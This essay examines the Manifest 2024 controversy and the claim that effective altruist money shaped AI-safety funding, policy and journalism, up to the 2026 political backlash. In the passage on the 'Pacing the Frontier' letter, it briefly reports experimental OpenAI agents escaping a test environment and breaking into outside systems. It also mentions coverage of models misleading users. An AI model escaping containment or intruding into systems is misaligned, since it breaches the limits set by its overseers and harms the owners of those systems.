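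Quillette also accused the reporters of treating opposing movements as one. The reporters had grouped effective altruism, rationalism and several futurist movements under a single label and said that these movements had influence with Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk. Andreessen is a leading backer of "effective accelerationism", whose supporters want to build AI as fast as possible, while most rationalists fear that this could kill everyone. This difference is a serious objection to any suggestion that the movements share a programme, but a weaker response to the complaint about Manifest, which deliberately brought the two camps together, including in a debate between Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the accelerationist Brian Chau.

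The attendee's other main complaint was about the word "eugenicist", which many readers associate with the Nazis. Anomaly uses "eugenics" to include choosing a partner for traits one would like in a child, or screening embryos. The Guardian article did give some of this context, describing Anomaly's paper as a call for "non-coercive" or "liberal eugenics" in a passage quoted by another critic of the festival.

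Austin Chen, who co-founded the prediction-market company Manifold and helped organise the festival, had invited about forty of its roughly sixty special guests. He asked people to blame him, not Lighthaven, for the choices. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to share and whom attendees would enjoy hearing, but he did not endorse all their views. He found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful but thought better of his longer essays. He argued that prediction markets need people who disagree enough to bet against each other, and that meeting in person reminds opponents that the other side is human.

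But Chen also acknowledged that, a couple of months before the festival, he and his fellow organisers had discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. He worried that such guests would drive reasonable people away and leave a more extreme crowd. He tried to balance them with speakers who were "warm, kind and gracious", but later thought he could have done more of this.

An attendee writing under a pseudonym believed that something like this had happened. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), the writer called the Guardian's article flawed, thought it unfair to describe the economist Robin Hanson as misogynistic, and saw no strong evidence of wrongdoing by Lightcone. But the writer agreed that the event had "platformed a lot of problematic people". The writer counted eight special guests at Manifest and LessOnline, a related event held at Lighthaven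 shortly before, who were associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a label for the belief in innate differences between races. The writer said these guests had attracted other people with the same interests, who used euphemisms to test how receptive strangers were. The writer still had a good time and would probably go again.

The count of eight relies on one person's classification. If all eight were among the 57 speakers listed on Manifest's website, they would make up about one in seven. Most of the programme was about other things, but one in seven is a large share for a festival on forecasting, and it supports the central complaint about the speakers. The evidence is stronger because the person who made the classification liked the event and distrusted the article.

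Whether the organisers were wrong to invite them is a separate question. One commenter on the attendee's account argued that controversy is the wrong test, because people can argue fiercely about nuclear power without threatening anyone in the room, whereas a belief that some races are inferior implies that some of those present do not belong there. Another replied that almost any belief will put somebody off, and that removing speakers for this reason lets anyone who is offended veto them. This reply is a stronger argument against expelling someone who has bought a ticket than against not inviting a speaker, because organisers have to choose among possible guests anyway.

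One professional forecaster, the kind of person Manifest wanted to attract, wrote that he stays away because of speakers like Hanania. He first accused Hanania of thinking that using "they/them" pronouns is worse than genocide. Others pointed out that in the essay he had in mind, Hanania calls his own stronger reaction to pronouns "deranged". The forecaster withdrew the example but still wanted nothing to do with a festival that invited Hanania.

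Lightcone acted mainly as a landlord. Habryka said he would rent the campus to almost anyone who paid enough, including AI companies whose work he condemns more than anything said at Manifest. But he also thought the festival was great overall and said he would have subsidised it. Bankman-Fried's connection to the speakers is much weaker, because his company had collapsed nineteen months before they arrived and Lightcone had already spent nearly all of his grants.

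## The argument that effective altruist money shaped the AI-risk agenda

According to Quillette, the Guardian's article on Lighthaven also said that effective altruism and related movements had influence over leading figures in technology. Academic critics were already making a longer version of this argument, and the Trump administration took up part of it in September 2026.

The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one. First, a few effective altruist donors supply much of the money for AI safety. Second, their money determines which questions researchers study and who gets to study them. Third, some of the researchers they fund go on to work for governments. Fourth, the attention these researchers draw to the risk of human extinction leaves less for the harm AI already does, such as discrimination by algorithms.

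### The critics' history

Gleiberman (2023) gives the most detailed history in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman traces the agenda to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In the 1980s and 1990s, a prominent group of libertarian transhumanists wanted to build powerful technologies as fast as possible. In 2002, James Hughes urged his fellow transhumanists to emphasise safety and fairness instead, because that would win more public support. The next year, Bostrom gave a philosophical reason to prioritise safety. He calculated that settling space one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ human lives, but extinction would prevent all future lives, so avoiding it mattered more than speed.

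Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for the older project and thinks warnings of danger help protect that project, because someone who admits that AI could kill everyone sounds responsible and can then ask for support to build it safely.

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the wider family of ideas "TESCREAL", an acronym that begins with transhumanism and ends with effective altruism and longtermism. In *P(doom)*, Mathur (2026) describes the movements in this family as overlapping subcultures that grew out of the same assumptions. Crary accuses philosophers of "giving ideological cover to big AI".

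This history shows that the ideas and some of the people overlap, but it is weaker evidence of motive. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which fits Gleiberman's account because OpenAI was building the technology. Jaan Tallinn's current priorities fit that account badly. They include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and funders running a disguised campaign to build AI would have little reason to fund those.

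### A few large donors

Manifund, itself a small funder, keeps a running list of organisations that give money for AI safety. On 1 November 2026 its figures included these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
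| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| All 13 funders on the list | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, but Coefficient Giving is clearly the dominant funder. It provided about 72% of the money in 2025, or about 69% using its own lower figure of $351 million. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026, partly because of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

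There are even fewer major donors than funders. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Tallinn put in $34 million. Both men have backed Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka announced in July.

Effective altruism's priorities have changed too. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as work on long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety. Global health and development received about $150 million.

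The critics are therefore right about philanthropy, but the same would not be true of all AI safety work, because AI companies also pay their own staff to do it. Manifund's list leaves out that spending.

### What the money selects

A funder's choices matter more when it has most of the money. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for people to start new AI safety organisations, automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations it already supports to propose bigger plans. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the approval came twelve days after the first conversation.

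The selection of people is easiest to see in journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters' salaries for nine months in established newsrooms. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute have each given it between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's call for 2025 fellows said its ideal applicants were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later it wanted people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". Tarbell says it judges applicants on their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of ideology, but the first advertisement fits that claim less well than the second.

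A defender can answer that the donors followed an existing belief, since the Future of Humanity Institute was working on AI years before Open Philanthropy funded it. The worry also doesn't depend on the movement's grants. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, built his career at the University of Toronto and Google, and he too fears that AI could wipe out humanity.

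This is a good reply to the claim that donors invented the risk but a weaker one to the claim about selection, because donors can adopt someone else's belief and still decide how many people are paid to study it. Open Philanthropy's money helped MATS grow, and nobody knows what its fellows would otherwise have studied.

### Fellows in the Senate and letters from the labs

The best-known route into government is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Washington. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon, and that Horizon had funded fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices.

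Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, who work for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describe a specific case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy's own Technology Policy Fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI in 2023 and 2024. The paper calls this a direct channel of influence. The placement certainly gave Katz access to Heinrich, but showing influence would also require evidence of what Heinrich did differently because Katz was there.

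A more recent accusation concerns the campaign to slow AI down. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

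Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, presents this as a premeditated effort. Some of the links he describes are solid. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was previously a director at Longview Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode. Other links are weak, such as Hedley's account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Groups with effective altruist money helped organise the letter, but that does not explain why 1,300 people signed a request to slow the industry that pays them. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown.

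Companies also seek influence, and often have better access. Tani says OpenAI hired experienced political staff from both parties. He also attributes the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 to effective altruists who had helped found OpenAI. The board's vote did not give them control of the company. In September 2026 President Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax". Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and one official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

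Anthropic complicates any comparison because it is an AI company with effective altruist roots. Wang reports that it is the largest contributor to Representative Jay Obernolte's campaign committee and the second-largest to Representative Ted Lieu's. Both representatives introduced AI bills two days after the July disclosure. Critics of effective altruism and critics of corporate lobbying could both cite those donations as evidence.

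### Extinction and present harms

The last step of the argument matters most to people who work on discrimination, surveillance or labour conditions. Loi and his co-authors argue that longtermists' expected-value reasoning stops them from treating a human rights violation today as comparable in importance to extinction. They think this suits AI companies, which can fund research on a distant danger without threatening their current profits.

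The first point fairly describes how a strict longtermist would set priorities, but that isn't enough to establish crowding out. Crowding out means that work on present harms receives less than it would have if the extinction campaign had never existed. The second point overlooks much of what the donors support, including liability laws and speed limits, which would soon cost AI companies money.

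The gap in funding is large. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announced a joint commitment smaller than many single grants in AI safety. Humanity AI, another pooled fund, gave the Partnership on AI $500,000 in May 2026 for work on transparency and accountability (Partnership on AI, 2026). But without AI safety, Moskovitz's AI money might have gone to his foundation's other large causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, rather than to groups like these.

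The AI-risk agenda more plausibly draws attention away from present harms, since newspapers have limited space and legislators limited time. Loi and his co-authors assert that this happens but do not measure it. The Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, unintentionally supplied some evidence against the claim. Its reporters reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows, hoping to show how the donors' concerns shaped coverage. They found stories about chatbots and self-harm, eating disorders, insecure personal data, deepfakes, bigoted output from models and the energy used by data centres. Only a few of the topics, such as models that mislead users in pursuit of their own ends, were close to the movement's fears about extinction. One fellowship cannot settle the question, but in this case effective altruist money paid for reporting on present harms.

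### How the accusation spread in 2026

*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. In mid-September the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and a post from an account linked to the department showed Trump with a raised fist and promised that the country would never be effective altruist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations that wanted tougher regulation.

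The following week Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who does not work there, wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". The memo named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests that the campaign targets effective altruists because they are easy to caricature, being mostly young, white, male, highly educated and left-leaning, and because attacking them can discredit a wider fear of AI before it leads to legislation. That fear has spread beyond the movement. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

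Critics on the left attacked the movement for different reasons. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, considered its excesses far worse than the doom-mongering that Trump objected to. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accused it of giving Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. Jacobin described AI safety funding as a way for a privileged subculture to pass money among its own members. It also argued that safety research often makes AI more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has made models perform better but has not solved alignment.

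Jacobin also argued that AI safety can hardly be a neglected cause when Anthropic has just gone public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. This confuses a company's market value with spending on safety. The flotation does, however, strengthen a complaint from people who share the movement's fears. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, whereas the White House thinks they want to hold AI back. There are examples to support both views, since people with ties to the movement have campaigned for a slowdown and also helped to build Anthropic.

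Sources disagree about how far Anthropic belongs to the movement. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization" and predicts that the IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars. Scribner cites *Time*'s finding of deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy. But she and Dario Amodei both reject the label for themselves, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, told *Wired* that effective altruism was "not a theme" there.

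Donors who hold Anthropic shares have a conflict of interest. They will probably lose money if governments slow AI development, so they may be less keen to fund people who ask governments to do that. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default give away any stakes from their investments in AI companies, so that these could not influence their policy grants. The Against Malaria Foundation will receive the shares. The rule does not apply to Anthropic's employees or other shareholders who become donors. The Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder, goes further and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their staff.

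### Effective altruist money at the Guardian

The Guardian has also received money from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, for reporting on farming. In November 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $886,600 over two years to theguardian.org, a non-profit that supports the paper's journalism. Open Philanthropy's *Journalism on Factory Farming and Animal Cruelty* (2020) announced another $900,000 over two years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of $450,000, intended to last about a year. The three grants totalled just over $2.2 million.

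The terms required the Guardian to label everything the money supported and gave Open Philanthropy no editorial control. The first grant was to pay for about one article a week, and Open Philanthropy hoped the series would bring animal welfare to the attention of journalists, policymakers and business leaders.

GHG Guru, a blog at the University of California, Davis, called the series "advertorial copy". It objected that Open Philanthropy had invested in Impossible Foods, which makes meat substitutes, and so stood to gain from articles critical of livestock farming. The blog acknowledged that the Guardian had been open about the funding. "Advertorial" is too strong for articles that a newspaper's own editors control, but the objection remains that a donor with a stake in the subject had paid for weekly coverage of it.

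The Guardian has also hosted a reporting placement through Tarbell's programme. Tarbell lists it among the newsrooms that took part in the year before the 2026 fellowship, and the Washington Examiner also lists it. Tarbell says it never directs coverage and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but he advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

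None of this shows whether such funding softens the paper's coverage of effective altruism. The farming money had probably run out by November 2022, when the articles on FTX and longtermism appeared, and the Lighthaven article came out before the 2025 fellowships.

The Guardian's clearest financial link to an AI company came through a different donor. In February 2026 it launched "Reworked", a series on AI and work. InPublishing says theguardian.org supported the series in partnership with the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Omidyar had bought nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic, according to the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar*. The series did not mention the shares at launch. The Guardian later added a disclosure that did not give the size of the holding. It told the Daily Caller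 News Foundation that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from its editorial decisions.
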